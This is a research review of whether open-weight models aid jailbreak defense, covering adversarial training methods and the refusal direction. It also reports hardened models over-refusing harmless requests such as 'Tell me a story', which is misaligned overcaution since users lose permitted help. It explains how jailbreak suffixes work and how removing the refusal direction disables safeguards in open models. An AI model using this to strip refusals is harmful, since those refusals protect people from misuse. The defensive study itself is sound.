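# The defensive value of open-weight models for research on jailbreak robustness

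## The claim that open weights help defenders, and the terms it uses

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run, inspect and modify. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are examples. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and users reach it only through a service. Developers of both kinds train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding inputs, called jailbreaks, that get a harmful answer anyway. Research on jailbreak robustness aims to make models keep refusing when someone tries a jailbreak.

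Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that academic researchers have mostly evaluated AI systems with openly available parameters. One argument for releasing weights, drawn from this practice, is that outsiders who can look inside a model find better ways to protect models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists research by safety organizations and universities as one of four broad benefits of open release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes easier safety research among the advantages of open models.

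More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, made a related point in a July 2026 letter, writing that open models "broaden defensive capability" (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). They were referring partly to using models to defend computer networks. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used open-weight models this way to investigate a break-in after the safeguards on closed models mistook its analysis for an attack. The narrower claim about jailbreaks is that open weights led to better ways of making language models themselves resist misuse.

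### How a chat model learns to refuse

Developers first pre-train a chat model, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting model will continue almost any text, including harmful text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal.

Developers usually then train the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same request. The developer trains a second model to predict which answer they will prefer, then adjusts the chat model's weights to favor answers that the second model scores highly. A variant called RLAIF replaces the human raters with an AI system. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the second model and trains on the compared answers directly.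 When raters prefer a refusal to a harmful answer, this training makes refusals more likely. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call the outcome a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

A model's refusal of harmful requests is a learned tendency, not a fixed rule. A jailbreak gets the model to produce output that it can produce but usually doesn't. Developers try to remove harmful abilities through fine-tuning, but as Casper and colleagues describe, those abilities can resurface under a jailbreak or after a little more training.

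Jailbreaks differ from two other kinds of attack, prompt injection and tampering. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in material that the model processes, to make the model act against its own user. Tampering means changing the weights, which anyone who holds them can do. Someone who can retrain a model to stop refusing has little need of a jailbreak, so resistance to jailbreaks protects most where attackers cannot access the weights. The claim that open weights help defenders is therefore largely a claim that open models help make closed models safer.

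### What each level of access shows

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish three levels of access to a model, each including everything the previous one offers.

| Access | What a researcher can observe | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | The model's answers | Test sets, hand-written attacks, search by trial and error |
| Output probabilities (often called grey-box) | The probability of each possible next token | Measuring how close a refusal came to failing |
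| Full weights (white-box) | Weights, activations and gradients | Gradient-guided attacks, study of internal representations, retraining |

Activations are the vectors of numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. A gradient is a list of the rates at which a chosen quantity, such as the probability of a refusal, would change if each number it depends on changed slightly.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. A model refuses a request for help getting into a neighbor's locked shed. With text only, the researcher learns that the model refused. With output probabilities, the researcher also learns that the refusal had a probability of 0.90. With the weights, the researcher can compute how strongly the logarithm of that probability depends on the vector that represents each word. Suppose the sensitivity is 3.0 for "neighbor's" and at most 0.1 for every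 other word, so the refusal depends almost entirely on "neighbor's". Moving that word's vector by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the probability most would cut it from 0.90 to about 0.67, while moving any other word's vector by the same amount would leave it at 0.89 or above. The text of the answer doesn't show this dependence, and a researcher without the weights could only estimate it by rewording the request many times and comparing the results.

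One backward pass through the model computes these sensitivities for every word, activation and weight. But a gradient describes the effect of small changes to continuous numbers, and words change in jumps, so a high sensitivity only suggests where to look, and the researcher still has to check it. Nasr and colleagues still considered gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable in 2025, and recommended methods that work directly on the text. Gradients also help attackers as well as defenders, because an attacker can use a direction that weakens a refusal.

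A developer can give outsiders white-box access without releasing the model publicly. In what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, outsiders can run any white-box procedure they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. Some companies already sell a small part of this access by letting customers fine-tune a closed model through an interface.

### How researchers score robustness

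A robustness test needs a set of harmful requests, an attack that turns each request into one or more inputs, and a judge that decides whether the model's answer counts as harmful. The main result is the attack success rate. In the notation of Mazeika and colleagues, for an attack that produces N inputs x₁ to x_N aimed at a harmful behavior y,

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to one input, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. If 8 inputs out of 100 succeed, the rate is 8%.

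That figure means little without the test conditions. If each attempt succeeds 8% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker with ten attempts per request gets through about 57% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the success rate could also shift by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model may generate before its answer is judged, and earlier papers had not used a standard value. They counted at least nine different test procedures in prior work, with results that were not comparable.

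HarmBench was their remedy, and it became a common test set. It contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 in text and 110 that involve images, in seven subject areas: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities and general harm. A hundred of the text behaviors come with detailed background material, which is meant to make them hard to accomplish with a search engine alone. One researcher spent ten minutes searching online for each of 20 such behaviors and could accomplish none of them, but could accomplish half of a sample from AdvBench, an older test set. Developers of attacks and defenses may tune on 100 behaviors and must leave the other 410 for the final test. Answers run to 512 tokens.

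Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned the judge for most behaviors from Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. They preferred an open judge because a company can change or withdraw a closed one, making old scores impossible to reproduce. They also tested candidate judges on awkward cases, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then complies.

The judge counts a clear attempt at the harmful behavior as a success even when the content is wrong, so a program that would not run still scores 1. This rule separates a model's willingness from its competence, which suits research on refusals. The attack success rate therefore does not measure harm, because a weak model can attempt every harmful request and still give an attacker nothing useful.

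A model that refuses everything would have an attack success rate of 0%, so researchers also check that the model keeps its ordinary abilities. Mazeika and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge scored out of ten. Their model hardened against attacks scored 6.0, compared with 6.5 for a similar model without the hardening. They took this to mean that general performance was preserved, though half a point is a noticeable drop. A fuller check would also count how often the hardened model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

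HarmBench dates from early 2024 but is still in use. Nasr and colleagues ran their jailbreak tests on it in 2025, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) presents it as a standardized benchmark for the field.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case that open weights have helped defenders against jailbreaks needs five premises:

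1. Researchers developed important defenses on open-weight models.
2. Those defenses work.
3. Developers use them in systems that attackers target.
4. Without open release, the defenses would not have come, or would have come later.
5. The harm they prevent exceeds the harm that the same weights enable.

Most of these are matters of degree, and they multiply, so a low value for any one of them reduces the whole benefit, however high the others are. If a defense stops half of the jailbreaks that would otherwise succeed, covers a third of the targeted use, and arrives one year earlier because of open release, its defensive benefit is a half times a third, or one sixth, of a year's worth of jailbreak harm.

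The origin of the defenses is the easiest part to check, because researchers report which models they trained. Mazeika and colleagues built their hardened model from the open weights of Mistral 7B, and 24 of the 33 models they tested were open. The most important lines of work here are adversarial training, the discovery of a refusal direction inside models, and circuit breakers, which disrupt harmful internal states. Equally important defenses that companies developed on their own closed models, or that do not require access to a model's weights, would count against the premise. Filters on inputs and outputs are the obvious candidate. Mazeika and colleagues described filtering in 2024 as the most widely used defense in production, although a filter can itself be a small model trained from open weights.

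A low attack success rate on a fixed list of old jailbreaks is weak evidence that a defense works. Nasr and colleagues argue that a fair test requires attackers who tune their methods to the defense and put substantial resources into doing so. They consider only whether a defense breaks, not how hard it is to break. Difficulty also matters when estimating harm prevented, because a defense that a skilled team can break after several days may still stop most casual misuse. Strong evidence for the premise would be a low success rate under adaptive attack, with the model's ordinary abilities intact and the result repeated by people who did not invent the defense.

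Use in deployed systems is harder to establish from outside. Evidence of it could include technical reports in which developers name their safeguards and engineers' accounts of where a method came from. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide review of the evidence on AI risks, describes adversarial training as almost universal on state-of-the-art models, and tools for interpreting a model's internals as little used in production so far. But knowing that a company uses a technique doesn't establish where the technique came from, since the company may have developed its own version. A developer that doesn't mention a technique may still use it, because developers have commercial and security reasons to keep their safeguards private.

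The counterfactual premise depends on what other ways researchers had to do the same work. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that weights are essential for several forms of research on interpretability, security and safety. It also argues that the safety measures on closed models make some experiments impossible, and that companies retire closed models so often that others cannot repeat published work. However, companies could give outside researchers white-box access to hosted models, and their own staff have always had the weights. The strongest evidence would be cases of parallel discovery. If a closed laboratory reached the same defense within six months without help from open research, then openness made the defense available at most six months sooner.

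Comparing harms is the hardest part, because both the added benefit and the added risk are differences from a world that nobody can observe. Kapoor and colleagues offer a procedure for assessing the added risk. An analyst names the threat, describes the risk and defenses that exist without open models, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven published studies of misuse against this procedure and found six incomplete. They also acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh added benefit against added risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats the added risk from open-weight models, relative to closed ones, as unclear.

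Documented cases in which a defense from open research stopped misuse would support the premise, and documented harm from open models whose safeguards had been removed would count against it. Two factors from an older debate over publishing AI research, discussed in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), also bear on the comparison: whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether defenders can absorb it and deploy a fix. The second is disputed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety, treats the history of open-source security tools as encouraging, while Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reply in *Can Open Be Too Open?* that patching a language model is harder than patching a program.

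### Past releases and the next one

People who argue about open weights often treat two questions as one. The first is about total benefit, and asks whether defenders are better off than they would be if no open models existed. The second is about marginal benefit, and asks whether one more release would help, given the models anyone can already download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose, and marginal benefit can be defined the same way.

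The first capable open model let outside researchers compute gradients and read activations in a system of that kind for the first time, but a fiftieth similar model allows few new experiments. A new release adds more if it has something that earlier ones lack, such as a different training method or much greater ability. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues compared six families of models and found no link between size and robustness within a family, but large differences between families. If that still holds for current models, researchers may learn less about robustness from a larger version of a familiar model than from a model that was trained differently.

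Marginal harm also depends on what is already available. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* treats the decision to withhold a model as a delay, which may be long for one actor and short for another. If an equally capable model is already on the internet, withholding a second one delays hardly any attackers and barely hinders researchers. The decision is harder when a release would raise the level of ability available to everyone. Attackers gain that ability directly, while defenders benefit only to the extent that weaker models could not have served for the same research. That depends on how well a defense found on one model carries over to another.

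Small marginal effects also accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the harm from misuse by 3%, an illustrative figure, total harm would rise by 34%, although no single increase would look alarming. Benefits accumulate in the same way, as long as each release brings new research.

No one can recall model weights once they are public. If a developer withholds its next model, researchers who rely on today's open models will still have them and can continue the work those models make possible.

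## Adversarial training against optimized attacks

Adversarial training means attacking a model while training it, so that it learns to withstand the attacks. Researchers first used the method on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing an image slightly. Adapting it to jailbreaks was harder, because searching for effective text takes far longer than searching for an effective change to an image. Three methods published in 2024 reduced the search time in different ways, and researchers developed all three on open-weight models.

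### The inner step and the outer step

The standard objective has one optimization inside another:

min_θ E_(x,y)∈D [ max_δ∈T(x) L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and f_θ for the model with those weights. D is the training set, in which each input x comes with a correct output y, and E is the average over that set. The symbol δ is a change to the input, and T(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights fixed and looks for the change that raises the loss most. The outer step holds that change fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss.

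For jailbreaks, each training example has three parts: a harmful request x, a refusal r and a harmful answer h. The inner step looks for the change that makes the harmful answer most likely:

δ* = argmax_δ∈T(x) log p_θ(h | x + δ)

where p_θ(h | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives h in reply to the changed request. The outer step then minimizes

E_D [ log p_θ(h | x + δ*) − log p_θ(r | x + δ*) ] − E_Dᵤ [ log p_θ(a | u) ]

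The first term, the away loss, makes the harmful answer less likely. The second, the toward loss, makes the refusal more likely. The third is a utility loss over a separate set Dᵤ of ordinary requests u with good answers a. Without it, a model could achieve a low loss by refusing everything. This is no longer strictly a min-max problem, because the inner step only raises the probability of h, while the outer step minimizes a loss made up of all three terms.

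Training has to repeat the search for attacks because changing the model's weights can change which attacks work. Suppose three changes to a request raise the chance of a harmful answer to 5%, 20% and 70%. The inner step picks the one that gives 70%, and the outer step trains the model until that change gives only 2%. With the new weights, the change that used to give 20% may give 40%. Training on a fixed list of attacks would miss this. Mazeika and colleagues note that a 2023 experiment with training on a fixed list had negative results.

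### What the suffix attack optimizes

In July 2023 Andy Zou and three co-authors published a jailbreak, usually called GCG, that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. It searches for the suffix s that makes a chosen harmful reply t to the request x most likely, by minimizing −log p_θ(t | x ⊕ s), where ⊕ means joining two strings. The search uses gradients, so the attacker needs white-box access to the target model or a surrogate.

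Searching for an adversarial suffix is slow because tokens are discrete. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 has about 10⁹⁰ possible forms. Gradients only narrow the choice, so the attacker still has to run the model on many candidates. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100 data-center chip to produce one suffix against a model with 7 billion parameters. Their training run used eight suffixes at each of 500 steps, so searching for each one from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 hours on one chip.

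### R2D2, which trains on suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues avoided most of that computation by reusing suffixes. Their method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), keeps a pool of 180 harmful requests, each with a suffix. Each training step draws eight requests from the pool, improves their suffixes with five rounds of search against the current model, and then updates the model's weights. Every 50 steps, a fifth of the pool is reset to keep it varied. Training Mistral 7B with R2D2 took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 chip-hours, about a tenth of the compute needed to start each search afresh.

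The suffix attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model tested. But averaged over all the attacks, the R2D2 model ranked third in robustness, behind two Llama 2 chat models. It improved least against attacks that didn't resemble the suffixes it was trained on, including those in which a second language model rewrites the request.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, measured the same weakness in June 2024. They compared the R2D2 model with Mistral's ordinary chat model:

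| Attack | Success on ordinary Mistral | Success on R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| Optimized suffix, as in training | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Hand-written jailbreaks | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% |
| Rewriting by a second model | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| Rewritten requests developed on another model | 85.8% | 68.7% |
| Direct changes to the vectors that represent words | 92.1% | 46.3% |

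R2D2 generalized to hand-written jailbreaks and translations, but barely to attacks that reword the request. A reworded request reads like normal text and can differ from the original throughout, while a suffix leaves the original request intact. A model can therefore learn to resist suffixes without learning to recognize a harmful request in new words. In the same comparison, Mistral with circuit breakers did better than R2D2 against both rewording attacks.

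The two models had different training, so the table does not isolate the effect of R2D2. Mistral's chat model complied with more than half of plain harmful requests, and some of the gain may come simply from teaching the model to refuse. The loss of ability is also hard to attribute to R2D2 alone. Zou and colleagues give MT-Bench scores of 6.00 for R2D2 and 7.60 for the ordinary model. But Mazeika and colleagues started from Mistral's base model and used only supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers alongside the adversarial losses, so part of the gap may reflect weaker general fine-tuning. Mazeika and colleagues had also measured the ordinary model at 6.5, so the size of the gap depends on who ran the test.

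MT-Bench also did not reveal a problem that appeared in conversation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) wrote 40 harmless requests in the blunt style of HarmBench's harmful ones, and the R2D2 model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but would tell one when asked politely, so it had partly learned to refuse a grammatical style. The model refused mainly when the chat template, the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a conversation, was on. Researchers usually run standard multiple-choice tests without the template, so those tests did not reveal the problem either.

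### Continuous adversarial training, which changes word vectors

Xhonneux and colleagues removed the search through text altogether. A language model first converts each token v into a vector E(v), called its embedding. In continuous adversarial training, the inner step adds a small vector δᵢ to each embedding, so that the model receives

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i

where ‖δᵢ‖ is the length of the added vector and ε is the longest length allowed. Embeddings are continuous, so the researcher can follow the gradient directly, and ten gradient steps were enough. The resulting vectors usually match no real token. An attacker who can only type text could never send them, which made it uncertain whether resisting them would help against real jailbreaks.

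They trained five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters from the Gemma, Phi-3, Mistral, Zephyr and Llama 2 families. By their count, a full run took 234,000 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with about 166 million for R2D2, a ratio of roughly 700. Their count assumes 2,000 steps of R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, which would still give a ratio of about 180.

On 40 HarmBench requests, the suffix attack's success rate fell from 70% to 5% on Gemma, from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral and from 42.5% to 5% on Llama 2. The robustness therefore carried over from vectors to text, but it carried over less well to rewriting by a second model, where success fell from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral and stayed at 40% on Phi-3. With only 40 requests, each success changes the rate by 2.5 points, so small differences between models mean little.

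All the models lost some ability. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 6.74 to 5.81 and Gemma's from 5.76 to 4.64. Phi-3 answered 65% of the harmless requests, down from 97.5%. A variant of the method, based on preference training similar to DPO, did better on Phi-3. The success rates of the suffix and rewriting attacks both fell to 0%, and the model still answered 90% of the harmless requests. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran this variant without the perturbations, the suffix attack succeeded about as often as before, so the gain came from the perturbations.

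The form of the away loss also mattered. R2D2 uses −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. This loss is 2.3 at p = 0.9 but only 0.01 at p = 0.01, so it has little effect once the harmful answer is unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues instead minimized log p, which has no lower limit. Because a model could keep reducing it at the expense of everything else, they added a cut-off. They also tried R2D2's loss but found no setting that produced a model both robust and useful.

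Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer a mathematical account of why changes to embeddings help against text. They study a much simpler model, a linear transformer that sees N solved regression examples and predicts the answer to another. An attacker may alter the last M examples, each by at most ρ. They prove that the trained model's worst-case error R satisfies

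R ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix (the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions), σ_min is the smallest of them, and O(·) hides constant factors. For a given embedding matrix, a larger ε in training lowers the bound on error from changes to the inputs themselves. This makes the empirical result less mysterious, but it doesn't settle the matter for language models. The singular values come from training and may change with ε, the O(1) term doesn't shrink, and a lower bound on the worst case need not mean a lower error in practice.

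### Latent adversarial training, which changes activations

In July 2024, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues moved the perturbation to later layers of the model in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*. Fine-tuning often leaves harmful abilities in place, and later layers represent more abstract features than the embeddings do, so the team hypothesized that training against perturbations there would do more to remove those abilities.

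Write the model as two parts: z_θ(x), which turns a request into activations, and g_θ, which turns activations into an answer. The inner step finds

δ* = argmin_δ L(g_θ(z_θ(x) + δ), h), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

and the outer step solves

min_θ E_D [ L(g_θ(z_θ(x) + δ*), r) ]

where ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary length of the perturbation and L(·, h) is small when the model gives the answer h. The inner step therefore pushes the activations toward the harmful answer, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite the push. The norm bound ε limits how strong the push can be. When Xhonneux and colleagues attacked embeddings with no bound at all, the attack defeated every model they tested it on, hardened or not.

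Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, each with its own bound, and only at the positions of the request. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and combined the method with refusal training and perturbed embeddings, so their results don't isolate its effect. On Llama 2, the combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure while using about 1/36 of the GPU-hours. A single A100 or H100 could complete each run in under 12 hours.

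On Llama 3, the suffix attack's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%, and the success rate of rewriting by a second model fell from 8.9% to 3.3%. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the MT-Bench score hardly changed. Refusal training without perturbations had already cut the suffix attack's success rate to 3.9%, which contrasts with what Xhonneux and colleagues found when they left the perturbations out. But refusal training alone didn't help against rewriting, which succeeded 14.3% of the time. The perturbations seem to have mattered most against rewriting, the attack R2D2 was weakest against.

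The success rates may be too high. The team checked the automated judge's results by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the answers it counted as successful attacks were false positives. They also found manual jailbreaks that worked on the hardened Llama 3.

### Retests and successors in 2025 and 2026

The people who invented each method produced these results. *MixAT* (2025) introduces a rival method and tests the earlier ones on one model, Zephyr 7B. It uses a stricter measure, the share of requests for which at least one of seven attacks succeeds, which is closer to what a determined attacker experiences. The last column below gives the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model still answers safe requests that sound dangerous.

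| Training of Zephyr 7B | Suffix attack | Rewriting by a second model | At least one attack succeeds | Safe requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Continuous, original developers' weights | 5.0% | 42.5% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Continuous, retrained | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Latent, retrained to stay close to the original model | 45.0% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 93.2% |
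| Latent, retrained with ordinary fine-tuning data | 20.0% | 27.5% | 52.5% | 38.4% |
| MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

By this measure, none of the three 2024 methods protected Zephyr well. Most also made the model refuse many safe requests, and the one version that stayed helpful was barely more robust than the undefended model. The latent version with the lowest attack success rate scored 22.9% on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

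However, the comparison may understate how well latent training works. Sheshadri and colleagues had released their own hardened weights for Llama 3 8B, and at least one attack succeeded against that model for 40% of requests. The figure was 67.5% for the version that MixAT's developers trained themselves. Some of latent training's weakness in the table may therefore come from poorly chosen settings.

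Measurements of the same attack also vary widely between teams. In the *MixAT* tests, an attack in which a second model rewrites the request succeeded against R2D2 only 7.5% of the time, while Zou and colleagues measured 59.9% for nominally the same attack. Xhonneux and colleagues give 40% in their text and 60% in a table. The teams may have used different attacking models, numbers of attempts or chat formatting. The finding that R2D2 generalizes weakly still holds, because another rephrasing attack in the *MixAT* tests succeeded against it 65% of the time.

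MixAT addresses that weakness by perturbing the embeddings of harmful requests that a language model has already rephrased, so the inner step covers both new wordings and small changes around each one. This takes little more compute than continuous training. Its 0% against rewriting partly reflects training on similar attacks. The 12.5% against suffixes is more informative, since this version never trained on them. Adding suffixes to the training lowered the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded to 7.5%, but it took eight times the compute and led to more refusals of safe requests.

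Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute the problem to the training objective. Adversarial training minimizes average loss over a fixed dataset, but a developer cares about the loss over all the requests users might send. A stronger inner step finds more damaging perturbations around the requests in the dataset but does nothing about requests far from any of them. That would explain why a model can resist an elaborate optimized string and still fail when someone rewords the request or translates it into a less common language.

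Their remedy was to generate more varied requests. They used an open diffusion language model, which can fill in text before a given passage as well as after it, to work back from a harmful answer to requests that could plausibly have produced it. For each of HarmBench's 100 training behaviors, they generated 1,000 requests, kept the 16 most effective, and ran continuous adversarial training on the result. They did not limit the length of the perturbations, only the number of iterations in the inner step. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They also prove that the gap between the loss they minimize and the true loss is small if the generator closely matches how people phrase such requests, but that condition is an assumption.

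The loss of ability has proved hard to remove. Fu and Wang applied continuous training to six models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and had Llama 3 70B judge their answers against those of an older OpenAI model. The success rate of suffix attacks on Mistral 7B fell from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the share of its answers that the judge preferred fell from 91% to 16%. Qwen2.5 7B's share fell only from 91% to 77%, but suffix attacks still succeeded 20.6% of the time. Guided by their theory, Fu and Wang added a penalty that evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix. The penalty raised Mistral's share to 29% with similar robustness and Vicuna 7B's from 37% to 65% with slightly weaker robustness, but it lowered the share for the Llama 3 model they trained from 46% to 30%.

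All of these models are much smaller than the systems most people use. The largest is Qwen2.5 32B, which MixAT's developers adversarially trained. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the computing power to try models of 70 billion parameters. Greater size probably doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and, like HarmBench, finds that size does not predict robustness, though it does not test adversarial training.

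None of the models hardened in these experiments is a reasoning model, one that writes out intermediate steps before answering. The objective compares the probabilities of a refusal and a harmful answer directly after the request, but a reasoning model may produce thousands of tokens before giving either, so it isn't obvious how to apply the objective to such models. A researcher would have to decide whether to train on the reasoning, the final answer or both, and the inner step would take more compute if it had to account for the reasoning.

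### Which steps need the weights

The methods combine steps that need white-box access with steps that anyone could carry out through a text interface.

| Step | Gradients needed | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimize a suffix (R2D2) | Yes, with respect to the input tokens | No |
| Perturb embeddings (continuous training, MixAT) | Yes, with respect to the embeddings | No |
| Perturb activations (latent training) | Yes, with respect to the activations | No |
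| Rephrase requests with another model (MixAT) | No | No |
| Generate requests with a diffusion model and keep the effective ones (Hu and colleagues) | No | No |
| Train the model to refuse (all methods) | Yes, with respect to the weights | Yes |
| Test with rewritten or hand-written requests | No | No |
| Test with newly optimized suffixes | Yes, with respect to the input tokens | No |

Perturbing embeddings or activations also requires inserting altered vectors into the model's computation, which a text interface doesn't allow. A service that lets customers fine-tune a closed model could support a limited version of adversarial training. The customer would collect successful text attacks, pair them with refusals and submit them as training data, and the developer's servers would compute the gradients. Repeating this cycle would be a slow form of the inner and outer steps. But a service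 that only trains a model toward supplied answers has no away loss, and the customer could not use it for continuous or latent training.

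## The refusal direction, used for defense and for removing safeguards

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one fixed direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses. Latent adversarial training, by contrast, has to search for a damaging change to the activations at every step. Defenders have since used the refusal direction to harden models and detect jailbreaks, but anyone with the weights can also use it to switch refusals off.

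### Subtracting one average from another

As a model processes a request, each layer adds its output to a running vector for every token. Arditi and colleagues recorded these activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other:

v = (1/|A|) Σ_(x∈A) z(x) − (1/|B|) Σ_(x∈B) z(x)

Here A is the set of harmful requests, B the set of harmless ones, and z(x) the activation vector for request x. Researchers call v a difference-in-means vector. The refusal direction, v̂, is v scaled to length 1.

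Subtracting the averages cancels what the two groups share, such as English grammar and the form of an instruction. The difference could still reflect topic or tone, so the subtraction alone doesn't show that v is related to refusal. To find out, a researcher has to change the activations along v and see whether the model's behavior changes.

This two-dimensional example uses invented numbers; real activation vectors have thousands of dimensions. Suppose the harmless average is (1, 2) and the harmful average is (4, 6). Then v is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v̂ is (0.6, 0.8). If a new harmful request has activations (5, 5), its component along v̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Projecting the direction out means subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (0.8, −0.6), a vector with no component along v̂.

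A harmless request at (2, 1) has a component of 2 along v̂, and projecting that out also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two requests are now identical, so later layers cannot treat them differently. In a real model they would still differ in the other dimensions, so the model can still give a relevant answer. Adding v does the opposite by moving the harmless request to (5, 5), where the harmful one started.

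### Results in 13 open models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. They computed candidate vectors at many points inside each model and kept the one that changed refusals most while changing other behavior least.

Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. With the direction removed, refusals fell sharply and the models gave unsafe answers. The team then added the direction while the models processed 100 harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the models began refusing those. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

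The two results support each other, because general damage to the model might explain why removal worked but would not make a model refuse a question about yoga. Other tests also showed little damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.9% on MMLU before the direction was removed and 79.8% after. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, on which the largest model of each family lost between 1.0 and 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse to discuss.

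On 159 HarmBench requests, removing the refusal direction succeeded as an attack 78% to 84% of the time on three Qwen models. On three Llama 2 models, it succeeded 4% to 23% of the time with Meta's default safety instructions in place and 61% to 80% of the time without them. People who run a model themselves choose its instructions, so they could achieve the higher rates.

The direction also helped explain why optimized adversarial suffixes work. Arditi and colleagues ran 128 harmful requests through Qwen 1.8B alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix. The direction stayed strong with the random suffix but fell to about the level of harmless requests with the adversarial one. The parts of the model that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. The experiment tested only one adversarial suffix, on the smallest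 model in the study, so it suggested a general mechanism but did not establish one.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradients instead of averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they found whole regions of directions that control refusal. Each region is a cone, the set of all sums

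λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the vectors bᵢ are at right angles to each other. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested.

Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other because later layers mix them. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular directions, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore used a stricter test, which counts two directions as independent only if removing either one leaves the other equally strong at every layer. They found several refusal directions that passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than removing the original direction did.

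Removing just one of several independent refusal directions was often enough to stop a refusal, so the directions don't seem to work as backups for each other. Having several may therefore not make refusal more robust, since each is another place where it can fail.

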